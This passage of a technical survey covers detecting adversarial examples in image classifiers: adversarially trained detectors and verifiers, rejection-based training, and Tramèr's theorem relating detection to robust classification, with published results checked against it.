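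The setting also affects how many false alarms AmI raises, and Ma and Ye's counts suggest that a low setting could cause a great many. They ran the C&W attack on 6,705 images with the setting at 5. The attack fooled the classifier on 1,320 of them, and AmI caught every one. But AmI also rejected 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the classifier still labelled correctly, or 92%, which makes the perfect detection rate much less impressive. These images were failed attacks, so the rate on clean images may be lower.

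*A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which proposes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, follows more of this advice than most papers. It reports separately how often an attack fools the classifier, how often those successes evade the detector, and how often both happen. It tests the detector with Bryniarski and colleagues' attack, and with a gradient-free attack to check for gradient masking. When a further attack targeted the detector's full score, robust accuracy with the detector alone was between 21% and 23% at a false-positive rate of 5%. The result hardly changed across three values of $\lambda$, so a poor choice of weight is less likely to have made the attack look weak.

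## Detectors trained against their own attackers

Most of the detectors described so far were trained on clean images alone, or on attacks aimed only at the classifier. A defender can instead attack the detector while training it. At each step, the defender searches for images that fool the classifier and get past the current detector, then adjusts the detector to reject them.

The idea extends adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacks on itself. For a detector with parameters $\phi$, the aim is

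$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{D(x,x') \le \epsilon} \ell_\phi(x')\Big]$$

where $\ell_\phi(x')$ is high if $x'$ fools the classifier and the detector accepts it. The training also includes clean images, because otherwise the detector could succeed by rejecting everything. The detector learns to resist only the attacks that the search finds, and Tramèr and colleagues warn that a model trained against an unreliable attack will not resist a stronger one.

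Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, argue for training only the detector and leaving the classifier unchanged. Adversarial training often makes a classifier less accurate on clean images. A separate detector doesn't change the classifier's labels, so the only loss is the clean images that the detector wrongly rejects. Their training attacks have to fool both the classifier and the detector, so they used Bryniarski and colleagues' method, which targets whichever model the image does not yet fool. They report significant improvements against adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, using six detector designs.

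### A second network that checks the label

In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far also keep the classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, to check its labels. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier.

For each training image with true label $y$, they choose a wrong label $r$ and look for a perturbed image $u$ within 8/255 under L∞ that makes this total as low as possible:

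$$\ell(f(u), r) - \ell(g(u), y) + 0.05\, G(u, r)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is the verifier, and $\ell(\cdot, c)$ is low when a network gives class $c$ a high probability. The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong label, and the second pushes the verifier away from the right one.

The third term, $G$, uses what Vashagh and Razavi-Far call activation signatures. For each class, they chose up to 256 activations in the classifier's late layers that best separated genuine images of that class from adversarial examples aimed at it, and recorded the typical values of those activations on clean images. $G$ is low when the activations of $u$ resemble those of a clean image of class $r$. Sabour and colleagues had a similar aim when they gave one image the activations of another.

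The verifier then learns to give $u$ its original label. It also learns from clean images, with a penalty if its probabilities differ from the classifier's. It has no "adversarial" class. In effect, it is a second classifier, trained adversarially.

Once training is over, the system no longer needs the signatures. It runs each image once through each network and computes the suspicion score

$$S(x) = 1 - g(x)_{C(x)}$$

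which is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. Suppose the classifier labels a perturbed dog "cat", and the verifier gives "dog" 60% and "cat" 25%. The score is 0.75. Each class has its own threshold, set at the value that 5% of clean images with that predicted label exceed. If the threshold for "cat" is 0.7, the system rejects the image. An attacker who raised the verifier's probability for "cat" to 35% would get it accepted, even if the verifier still thought "dog" more likely.

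The table gives the bypass rates when each attack targets the detector's own score, with about 5% of clean images rejected. The L∞ budget is 8/255 and the L2 budget is 3.0.

| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, L∞ | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Confidence, L∞ | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy, L∞ | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, L∞ | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
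| Simple classifier on activations, L∞ | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Verifier, L2 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The verifier is clearly better than the four common scores under L∞, but more than half of the successful attacks still get past it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches only 21.5% of them on CIFAR-10. Two L∞ attacks that Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not use in training bypassed the verifier at almost the same rates as PGD. This is only modest evidence that the verifier generalizes, because all three attacks use gradients, have the same budget and target the same score.

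The L2 attack bypasses the verifier almost every time on CIFAR-10 but much less often on STL-10. Image size may explain part of this difference. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 budget of 3.0 moves every value by about 14/255, well beyond the 8/255 used in training. STL-10 images are originally 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size the same budget moves every value by less than 5/255. The verifier may therefore fail on CIFAR-10 partly because the perturbation is larger than those used in training, and not only because it is of an unfamiliar kind.

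### What a 57% bypass rate means

A bypass rate of 57% leaves out attacks that failed to fool the classifier and clean images that the system mislabels or rejects, so it does not imply a robust accuracy of 43%.

These results can be roughly converted to robust accuracy because the attacks fooled the classifier at least 96.4% of the time. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier is right 93.0% of the time and the verifier rejects 5.6%. If the verifier rejects correctly and incorrectly classified images at the same rate, the system correctly labels and accepts about 88% of clean images. About 43% of those would also survive the attack, for a robust accuracy of about 38%. The ten published classifiers mentioned earlier have robust accuracies between 43% and 71% without a detector.

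The true figure is probably lower than 38%, because each attack aimed at one wrong label chosen in advance. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine and need only one to get past the verifier. The system does preserve accuracy on clean images. On the same 2,000 test images, the classifier was right 93.4% of the time and the verifier 85.7%, so using the verifier alone would lower accuracy by nearly eight points even without an attack.

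Nearly all of the detection comes from training against adaptive attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed this training on CIFAR-10, the AUC fell from 81.66% to 0.98% and the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. A second network with the same design is evidently no harder to fool than the scores in the table unless it has been trained on attacks against itself.

Detection was better without the activation signatures. On CIFAR-10, removing them raised the AUC from 79.1% to 83.2% and lowered the bypass rate from 57.2% to 51.1%. The pattern was the same on SVHN. The signatures did make the verifier more accurate on clean images. Both effects may have occurred because imitating a signature used up some of the training attack's budget, so the verifier learned from weaker attacks. Training on weaker attacks tends to improve clean accuracy but reduce robustness.

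### Teaching a classifier to be unsure

An older approach trains one network both to classify images and to show when it should not be trusted. Standard adversarial training asks for the right label with high confidence everywhere within the budget, and sets no requirement beyond it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead trained the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. With $K$ classes, the target for a perturbation $\delta$ is

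$$\lambda \cdot (\text{correct label}) + (1 - \lambda)\cdot \frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1 - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\Big)^{10}$$

For a clean image, $\lambda$ is 1 and the target is full confidence in the correct class. At a tenth of the budget, $\lambda$ is 0.35, so with ten classes the target for the correct class is about 41%. At the full budget, the target is 10% for every class. The training attack searches for the perturbation that gives a wrong class the highest confidence, which is also what an attacker needs to get past a confidence threshold.

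Stutz and colleagues hoped that the network would remain unsure when perturbations exceeded the training budget or were of other kinds. They tested it under L∞, L2, L1 (the total size of the changes) and L0 (the number of changes). The table shows the percentage of errors among accepted CIFAR-10 images, taking the worst result from several attacks on each image. In every row but the first, all three networks could reject images when their confidence was low. The threshold rejected about 1% of the clean images that the network labelled correctly.

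| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no rejection | 8.3% | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Clean, with rejection | 7.4% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| L∞, 0.03 (training budget) | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2, 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L1, 24 | 100% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| L0, 10 | 84.7% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

The new training lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points, compared with 8.3 for adversarial training. It also did much better against L2, L1 and L0 attacks, although it used only L∞ attacks. But it did slightly worse against L∞ attacks at the training budget, and made no real difference against an L∞ attack of twice that size.

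The network's measured robustness depended heavily on how hard the researchers attacked it. On SVHN, the best single attack produced an error rate of 23.6%, but combining all 84 attempts on each image raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues took the larger gap as a sign that their network was harder to attack, but it also meant that a better attack might reveal more errors.

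Chen, Raghuram and colleagues designed stronger adaptive attacks in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023). On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, confidence-calibrated training had a robust accuracy of 27.7%, while standard adversarial training with a confidence threshold had 50.0%. These figures count rejecting a perturbed image as a success. They tested only L∞ attacks, so they did not re-check the gains under L2, L1 and L0.

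They also found that the calibrated network rejected images after very small changes. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, its robust accuracy was 75.5% and it rejected only 1.8% of clean images. But for 99.3% of test images, some change of at most 0.02 made the network reject them. This follows from the training target, which starts lowering the confidence as soon as an image changes at all. Someone could therefore disrupt a system by getting images rejected, for example to make a car unable to read speed limit signs, without having to fool the classifier.

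### One detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained a separate detector for each class. The "cat" detector learns to give high scores to clean cat images and low scores to all other images, even after an attacker has altered those other images to raise their scores. The training is asymmetrical because it perturbs only the images from other classes.

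Yin and colleagues used the detectors in two ways. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier assigns a label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The generative version has no ordinary classifier. It assigns the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is low.

In their tests, an attacker had to make larger changes to evade the generative version than to evade the best detector in Carlini and Wagner's study. With 5% of clean images rejected, the average L2 change was 5.65 instead of 3.68 on MNIST, and 1.5 instead of 1.1 on CIFAR-10. After training on MNIST with perturbations of 0.3, the generative version also resisted perturbations of 0.4, at which an adversarially trained classifier misclassified 94.1% of images. The integrated version could match an ordinary classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, but only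 with a threshold that let through many more attacks. Yin and colleagues call the amount of computation needed to train ten detectors a major drawback.

Tramèr and colleagues included this defence among their thirteen, and at first expected it to survive. Its developers had designed an adaptive attack and found no sign of gradient masking. But once the developers' attack had fooled the classifier, it raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. An attacker only needs to fool the detector for the label the classifier gave to get past the integrated version. If the classifier says "cat", raising the "truck" detector's score wastes part of the perturbation budget.

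Tramèr and colleagues attacked each wrong class in turn and kept the most successful attack. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, this cut the integrated version's robust accuracy from 30% to 11% and the generative version's from 55% to 37%. Both are lower than the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training. More steps and restarts lowered the accuracy by only about one point, so the remaining robustness is probably real.

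They suspect that the training left a gap. It teaches the wrong detectors to give a perturbed image low scores but does not teach the right detector to keep its score high. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier avoids this particular problem because it learns to recover the correct label.

### Putting a price on rejection

Training a classifier to reject inputs requires deciding how heavily to penalize rejections. *ATRO* (2020) sets a penalty between 0 and 1/2 for rejecting an image, compared with 1 for a wrong label. With two classes, random guessing incurs an average penalty of 1/2, so a higher penalty for rejection would make rejecting pointless. If the penalty were 0, the classifier could avoid all penalties by rejecting every image.

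In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) trained a classifier together with the region of inputs it should reject. They also tried a simpler rule, in which an adversarially trained classifier rejects any image near the boundary between two labels. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a second score that estimates the probability the classifier gives to the true label. When the classifier's confidence is high but the second score is low, the predicted label is probably wrong.

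Chen and colleagues developed the boundary rule further. Their defence runs a short attack on each image, changing pixel values by at most about 1.4/255, and rejects the image if the label changes. An attacker therefore has to find an image that keeps the same wrong label after further small changes. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for several methods after training at 8/255, with thresholds that reject about 5% of correctly labelled clean images. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against consistency under attack.

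| Method | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-calibrated training | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Pang and colleagues' second score | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| TRADES, boundary rule | 57.1% | 21.9% |

The boundary rule beats a confidence threshold by about seven points at both budgets, but it requires running ten attack steps on every image the system receives. Pang and colleagues' trained score does no better than a plain threshold at 8/255. Every method loses most of its robustness when the budget doubles.

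Rejection also has a drawback that better training cannot entirely remove. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that two-class problems have a trade-off between robustness and performance on clean inputs, however the defender chooses which inputs to reject.

Adversarial training can make a classifier harder to fool but also make its confidence a worse guide to its remaining errors. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared six adversarial training methods and found that higher robust accuracy did not reliably bring better rejection. In one comparison under AutoAttack, classifiers trained with three of the stronger methods could classify only 18% to 26% of images while keeping the risk of error at 5%.

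Their own method trains the network to produce an amount of evidence, $e_c \ge 0$, for each class. The probability of class $c$ is $(e_c + 1)/S$, where $S$ is the sum of $e_j + 1$ over all classes. With ten classes and no evidence, every class gets 10%. If "cat" has 90 units of evidence and the other classes have none, "cat" gets 91%. Training searches for the perturbations that disturb the evidence most and penalises the disturbance. The system rejects images whose probabilities are too evenly spread.

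With basic changes to the training images, such as crops and flips, this method correctly labelled 88.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 55.4% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 85.1% and 51.6% for standard adversarial training. In a separate setting, removing the penalty reduced the average of clean and robust accuracy from 71.5% to 20.1%, so training against attacks was again essential. The attacks in these tests targeted the label but not the rejection score, so an adaptive attacker might get more errors accepted. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) found that robust training of the underlying classifier also helps detectors with provable guarantees.

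## Why detecting is about as hard as classifying correctly

Training a detector against attacks designed to fool it brings robust accuracy only to about the level that good classifiers reach without a detector. A theorem by Tramèr suggests why. A system that detects every attack within a budget ε can be turned into a classifier that gives the right label within ε/2. The classifier may take impossibly long to run, but building it requires no extra training data. Anyone who claims to detect all attacks at 8/255 is therefore also claiming to know how to classify images correctly under attacks at 4/255, and researchers have much more evidence about how hard that is.

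### From a detector to a classifier

The theorem treats a classifier and its detector as one system. As before, the system fails on an image if it mislabels or rejects the clean version, or if it accepts even one perturbed version with a wrong label. The share of images on which it fails is its robust risk with detection. Suppose this share is $\beta$, and the system mislabels or rejects a share $\alpha$ of clean images. Tramèr shows how to build a classifier that never rejects anything, is wrong on at most $\alpha$ of clean images, and has a robust risk of at most $\beta$ at ε/2. It handles each image as follows:

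1. Run the system on the image. If the system accepts it, return the system's label.
2. If the system rejects it, search all images within ε/2 for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

For example, suppose each image is a single number and the attacker has a budget of 8. The clean image, 50, shows a cat. The system labels 48 to 52 "cat", rejects 42 to 47 and 53 to 58, and labels 59 and above "dog". The attacker can move the clean image anywhere from 42 to 58 but never gets the label "dog", so the system succeeds on this image.

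Now the attacker targets the new classifier and moves the image by 4, to 54. The system rejects 54, so the classifier searches from 50 to 58. The only accepted whole numbers in that range are 50, 51 and 52, all labelled "cat", so the classifier returns "cat". If the attacker had moved the image by 5, to 55, the classifier would have searched from 51 to 59 and could have found 59 first and returned "dog".

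The general proof follows the same steps. Take a clean image $x$ with label $y$ on which the system succeeds at ε, and a perturbed version $\hat{x}$ within ε/2. If the system accepts $\hat{x}$, it must label it $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is also within ε. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is sure to find something, because $x$ itself is within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different accepted image, $x'$, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that image can be:

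$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The system has to reject or correctly label every image within ε of $x$. It accepted $x'$, so the label of $x'$ is $y$. The classifier is therefore correct for perturbations of size up to ε/2 on every image where the system succeeds for perturbations of size up to ε.

Codes for sending messages over a noisy line have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender repeats every bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets a mixture such as 001 or 011 and knows there was an error. To correct it, the receiver picks the nearest valid message. If the sender sent 000, this works after one flip, but after two flips the receiver gets 011 and wrongly picks 111. The code can therefore detect up to two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's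 version, clean images are the valid messages and the attacker's perturbation is the noise.

Since the construction works for any system, a proof that no classifier can do something also limits detectors. Tsipras and colleagues, for example, described tasks in which any classifier that is accurate enough on clean inputs must have a certain robust risk at some budget ε. By the theorem, a detector with the same clean accuracy must have at least that risk at 2ε. (Tramèr's text gives the detector's budget as ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε.)

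### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be used to build a system that detects attacks at ε. The system labels its input with the classifier, then searches every image within ε/2 of that input. It rejects the input if the classifier gives any of those images a different label.

Suppose the classifier correctly labels everything within ε/2 of a clean image $x$, and an attacker finds a mislabelled $\hat{x}$ up to ε away. The image halfway between the two is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly. The search around $\hat{x}$ therefore finds two different labels, and the system rejects $\hat{x}$.

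The system also rejects clean images whose label could change within ε/2, even when their current label is right. Its clean accuracy is therefore only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a CIFAR-10 classifier that gets 93.68% of clean images right and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. If the second figure is exact, the converse would give a detector for attacks at 16/255 that correctly labels 73.71% of clean images. It would reject 20% of clean images that the classifier labels correctly, four times the false-positive rate in many of the tests described earlier. Chen and colleagues' boundary rule is a rough, much faster version of the same idea that limits false alarms by searching only a small distance around each image.

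### Checking published claims

Papers on detectors rarely report robust risk with detection, but a lower limit on robust accuracy can be calculated from figures they report more often. An image can fail in three ways: the classifier gets the clean version wrong, the detector rejects the clean version, or the detector misses an attack. Robust accuracy is at least one minus the sum of these three rates, and it may be higher because one image can fail in several ways.

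Tramèr applies the theorem to a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021. On CIFAR-10, the classifier had a clean error rate of 5%. Against an adaptive attack with an L2 budget of 4, the detector missed at most 19% of adversarial examples while rejecting at most 20% of clean images. The three rates add up to 44%, so the system's robust accuracy with detection would be at least 56%. By the theorem, someone could then build a classifier with a robust accuracy of 56% at an L2 budget of 2, but the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%.

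The same detector's results on MNIST are even harder to believe. It missed at most 5% of attacks at an L2 budget of 8.9, again with up to 20% false positives. But that budget is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace a 3 with a clean image of an 8, which a detector should accept. The adaptive attack used in the test must have failed to find such images.

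Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers better than the best known at the time. The table gives a selection. The values in the last two columns are for half the budget shown in the third column.

| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
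| One detector per class (Yin) | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Added noise (Roth) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Last principal components (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far better than any known. This is true of most of them, but the one implied by the kernel density detector is better by seven points, and the one implied by one ImageNet detector by only two (7% against 5%).

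The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once listed signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. One is that the method seems to prove something much stronger, which the paper never discusses. None of the detector papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr's explanation is that most of them tested only fixed attacks, and the adaptive attacks in the others were probably too weak.

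A claim can also pass this check and still be wrong. Roth's detector passed it, although Tramèr and colleagues had already broken that detector in 2020. The check is most useful for deciding which results to doubt before anyone spends weeks designing an attack. For instance, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier has a robust accuracy of roughly 38% at 8/255, which implies roughly 38% at 4/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's review had 79% at 4/255, so the verifier's result is unsurprising.

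*A Few Large Shifts* reports one plausible result and one doubtful one. Under one adaptive attack, its detector raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier from 55.88% to 83.08%. Subtracting 5 points for clean images wrongly rejected leaves about 78%. If the budget was 8/255, this implies a classifier with about 78% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is plausible. But the detector also raised the robust accuracy of a much weaker classifier from 6.84% to 77.44%. By the same calculation, combining a nearly defenceless network with a lightweight detector would imply a classifier almost as robust as the best adversarially trained ones of 2022. The detector did far worse against the attack described earlier, which targeted its full score, so the attack behind the 77.44% result was probably too weak.

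### Do today's classifiers change the picture?

Classifiers have improved since Tramèr's review, so some claims that looked impossible in 2022 might be ordinary now. As of May 2026, the best results in Croce and colleagues' tables were 73.71% for CIFAR-10 under L∞ at 8/255, 84.97% for CIFAR-10 under L2 at 0.5, and 59.68% for ImageNet at 4/255. Wu, Song and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported slightly higher CIFAR-10 figures of 74.97% under L∞ and 86.06% under L2. The best 2021 classifiers in Croce and colleagues' tables have 66.56% and 82.32%, so the gains over four years were about eight and four points.

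These tables don't use the half-budgets in Tramèr's review, but some comparisons are still possible because a classifier is at least as accurate at a small budget as at a larger one. Four detectors' claims implied classifiers that would still be breakthroughs today. Yin's detector implied 90% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.85, and therefore at least 90% at 0.5, where the best recent figure is 86.06%. The Mahalanobis detector implied 81% at 10/255, and the detector by Li and colleagues implied 80% on CIFAR-10 at 13/255, while the best figure at 8/255 is 74.97%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implied 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, while the best figure at 4/255 is 59.68%.

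The worked example with 56% is harder to check because the leaderboard has no results for an L2 budget of 2. The 10% it was compared with may also be too low a baseline. It came from a classifier by Rebuffi and colleagues, whose L2 models are on the leaderboard under a budget of 0.5, and a classifier trained for a budget of 2 might do better at 2. A rise from 10% to 56% would still be much larger than the gains at 0.5, so I expect the comparison to hold, although the published tables can't confirm it.

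### Certified detectors

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can cause a failure on a given image, so weak attacks can't inflate a certified result. This makes certified systems a cleaner test of the factor of two. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues with a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues.

| Detector's budget | Certified accuracy with detection | Certified accuracy of the classifier at half the budget |
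|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The two research groups worked on different problems, yet their results were within two points of the theorem's prediction. The detector has one advantage in that it runs quickly, whereas a detector built from Zhang's classifier using the converse would need a slow search.

A certificate can sometimes replace that search. The system accepts an image if a certified classifier can prove that the label is constant within ε/2 of it, and rejects the image otherwise. This is fast, but certification methods often fail to prove that the label is constant even when it is, so the system rejects more clean images than an exhaustive search would.

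*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, published in October 2026, says Tramèr's construction needs too much computation to deploy and looks for a certified detector that runs in real time on an existing classifier. It uses the classifier's margin, which is the difference between the scores of the top two classes. Suppose the margin can change by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. The straight path from a correctly labelled image to an adversarial example within ε of it must cross a boundary between two labels, where the margin is zero, so the example's margin is at most $L\epsilon$. A detector that rejects every image with a margin of $L\epsilon$ or less will therefore catch all such examples, but it will also reject clean images with small margins. The method is practical only if $L$ is small enough that most clean images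 have margins above $L\epsilon$.

### Can slow computation buy robustness?

Tramèr's argument against the 12 detectors has a gap, because the theorem turns a detector into a slow classifier, but the argument compares it only with fast ones. If slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones, a detector's results could imply an excellent slow classifier without giving any reason to doubt those results.

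The slow step is the search for an accepted image. For CIFAR-10 and a detector budget of 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values can take up to 9 levels within half the budget, so there are up to $10^{2931}$ images to check. A defender could follow gradients instead, as adaptive attackers do to lower a suspicion score. But this search may fail, and an attacker could look for images that make it fail. Leaderboards don't help us judge how well slow classifiers might do, because Croce and colleagues exclude defences that run an optimisation loop on each input.

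Tramèr gives two reasons to think that robust classification is limited by training data, not computing power. First, Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a simple artificial task, more robust classifiers need more training data however much computing power is available. Second, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so it has enough computing power to fit them, but it still makes errors on new images. The theorem's classifier is also slow only when it labels an image, and its detector is trained in the ordinary way. This is a weaker use of computing power than unlimited training.

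Wu and colleagues' results only partly fit this view. When they trained their network on only the original CIFAR-10 training images, its robust accuracy under PGD was 56.9%. When 90% of the training images came from a generative model, it was 73.8%. The extra data helped, but the defender had used computation to produce it. A larger network and five times as much training also raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.3% to 75.0%. Both gains came from computation during training, so they are little evidence of whether a long search at test time would help.

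For certified defences, Tramèr accepts that slow computation probably helps, since anyone with unlimited time could certify a robust classifier by checking every image within the budget. Researchers have used cryptography to construct artificial tasks where robust classifiers exist but no efficient method can learn one. The theorem doesn't rule out good, fast detectors for those tasks. If classifying photographs were like those tasks, detection could be much easier than classification in practice. Tramèr thinks this unlikely because people recognise slightly altered photographs quickly, which suggests that an efficient robust classifier is possible.

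### Changes without a proper distance

The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The L2 and L∞ distances obey it, but the usual measure of an adversarial patch does not. A patch attack replaces one block of pixels, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign, and its size is the area of the block. Suppose an attacker changes a 5 by 5 block in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image, and the classifier's search then changes a 5 by 5 block in the bottom right corner. Each change is small, but the smallest single block that contains both is the whole image. A detector that catches every small patch is not guaranteed to handle the combined change correctly, so the proof does not apply to patch attacks.

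The converse also requires an image halfway between the clean one and the altered one. Such an image exists under L2 and L∞ because pixel values can be averaged. Tramèr states the converse for any distance, which is too general. For instance, if an attacker can replace one word of a sentence, no sentence lies half a word away from both versions.

### When the attacker can send anything

Being able to reject inputs matters much more when there is no limit on how much an attacker can change them. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs can't be expected to label a lung scan. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) studied how well a classifier can do on arbitrary inputs if it may decline to answer.

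In their model, the learner trains a two-class classifier, $h$, on $n$ labelled examples. An attacker who knows everything, including $h$, then chooses $n$ test inputs of any kind. The learner sees all the inputs together, without labels, before deciding which to reject. It must see them together because an attacker who finds a single error can submit it thousands of times, and each copy may look ordinary on its own, but the cluster stands out.

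The Rejectron algorithm looks for a second classifier of the same type that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. Since the training data can't show which of the two is right, Rejectron rejects the inputs on which they disagree. It then repeats the search until it finds no such classifier.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the error rate on test inputs and the rejection rate on ordinary inputs add up to about $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. $n$ is the number of training examples, and $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that this type of classifier can label in every possible way. For a classifier that labels points inside one interval on a line "yes" and all others "no", $d$ is 2. An interval can pick out any subset of two points, but with three points it can't include the outer two and leave out the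 middle one. With 10,000 training examples, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 1.4%. Ordinary learning, where training and test inputs come from the same source, has an error of about $d/n$, or 0.02%. They also prove that the square root is unavoidable when the test inputs can be anything.

There is no fixed limit on how many of the attacker's inputs the algorithm rejects, and there shouldn't be, because sometimes it should reject them all. The total variation limit given earlier still applies.

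These guarantees require strong assumptions. An input's correct label must be the same in training and testing, and some classifier of the chosen type must always be right. If the best one is wrong 1% of the time, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections much below the order of 10%. The VC dimension must also be small compared with the number of examples. A modern image network can have a VC dimension in the millions, so with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images the bound would exceed 100%.

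*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) returns to bounded perturbations and uses Tramèr's construction to design a learner that both sees the test inputs in advance and may reject them. The number of training examples this learner needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension, whereas the corresponding bound for rejection alone grows exponentially. The construction is still too slow to use, but it led the researchers to a practical algorithm.

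### Raising an alarm or giving a better answer

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare two defences in a setting that also has no perturbation budget. A trainer publishes a model, an attacker studies it and sends inputs, and a defender responds. In defence by detection, the defender only decides whether to raise an alarm. In defence by mitigation, the defender can also replace the model's answer with a better one. A defence fails if it lets a wrong answer through without an alarm or raises many alarms on ordinary inputs.

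In classification, a detector can be turned into a mitigator and vice versa. A detector becomes a mitigator if it outputs the model's answer along with its alarm. To convert a mitigator into a detector, it is enough to raise an alarm whenever its answer differs from the model's. This catches the model's error whenever the mitigator is correct, because each input has only one correct label.

Both conversions are fast, unlike Tramèr's, but the result is weaker. Gluch and Goldwasser's mitigator may raise an alarm instead of giving a correct answer, while Tramèr's classifier has to label every image. The result therefore doesn't provide a fast way to turn a detector into a classifier, which Tramèr left as an open problem.

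The equivalence fails for models that generate text or other outputs, because two different answers can both be right and disagreement no longer indicates an error. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which mitigation works but detection is impossible. Its inputs have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to an input at level $k$ is itself an input at least $\lfloor\sqrt{k}\rfloor$ levels higher. An attacker can feed the model's answers back to it until the inputs are too hard for the model. Encryption hides the level, so a detector can't distinguish a hard input from an ordinary one. A mitigator can produce a valid answer without identifying the attack, by collecting extra data after it receives the input. If training took $K$ examples, the mitigator needs only on the order of $\sqrt{K}$ more.

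The proof assumes that the trainer is honest, that everyone has limited computing power, and that three cryptographic tools exist: encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data, short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement, and signatures that nobody can forge. The task is artificial, designed to show a difference between the two defences, and nobody has shown that ordinary text generation has the same structure.

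## Whether several models together can spot a perturbed input

An ensemble is a set of models whose outputs a defender combines or compares, and it can do either of the jobs that Gluch and Goldwasser distinguish. It can give a better answer by returning the label with the most votes, or raise an alarm by rejecting any input on which the models disagree too much. Disagreement may indicate a perturbed input because all the models should label an ordinary photograph of a cat correctly, whereas an image altered to fool one model may not fool the rest. Tramèr's theorem still applies, because an ensemble that can reject inputs is a classifier with a detector.

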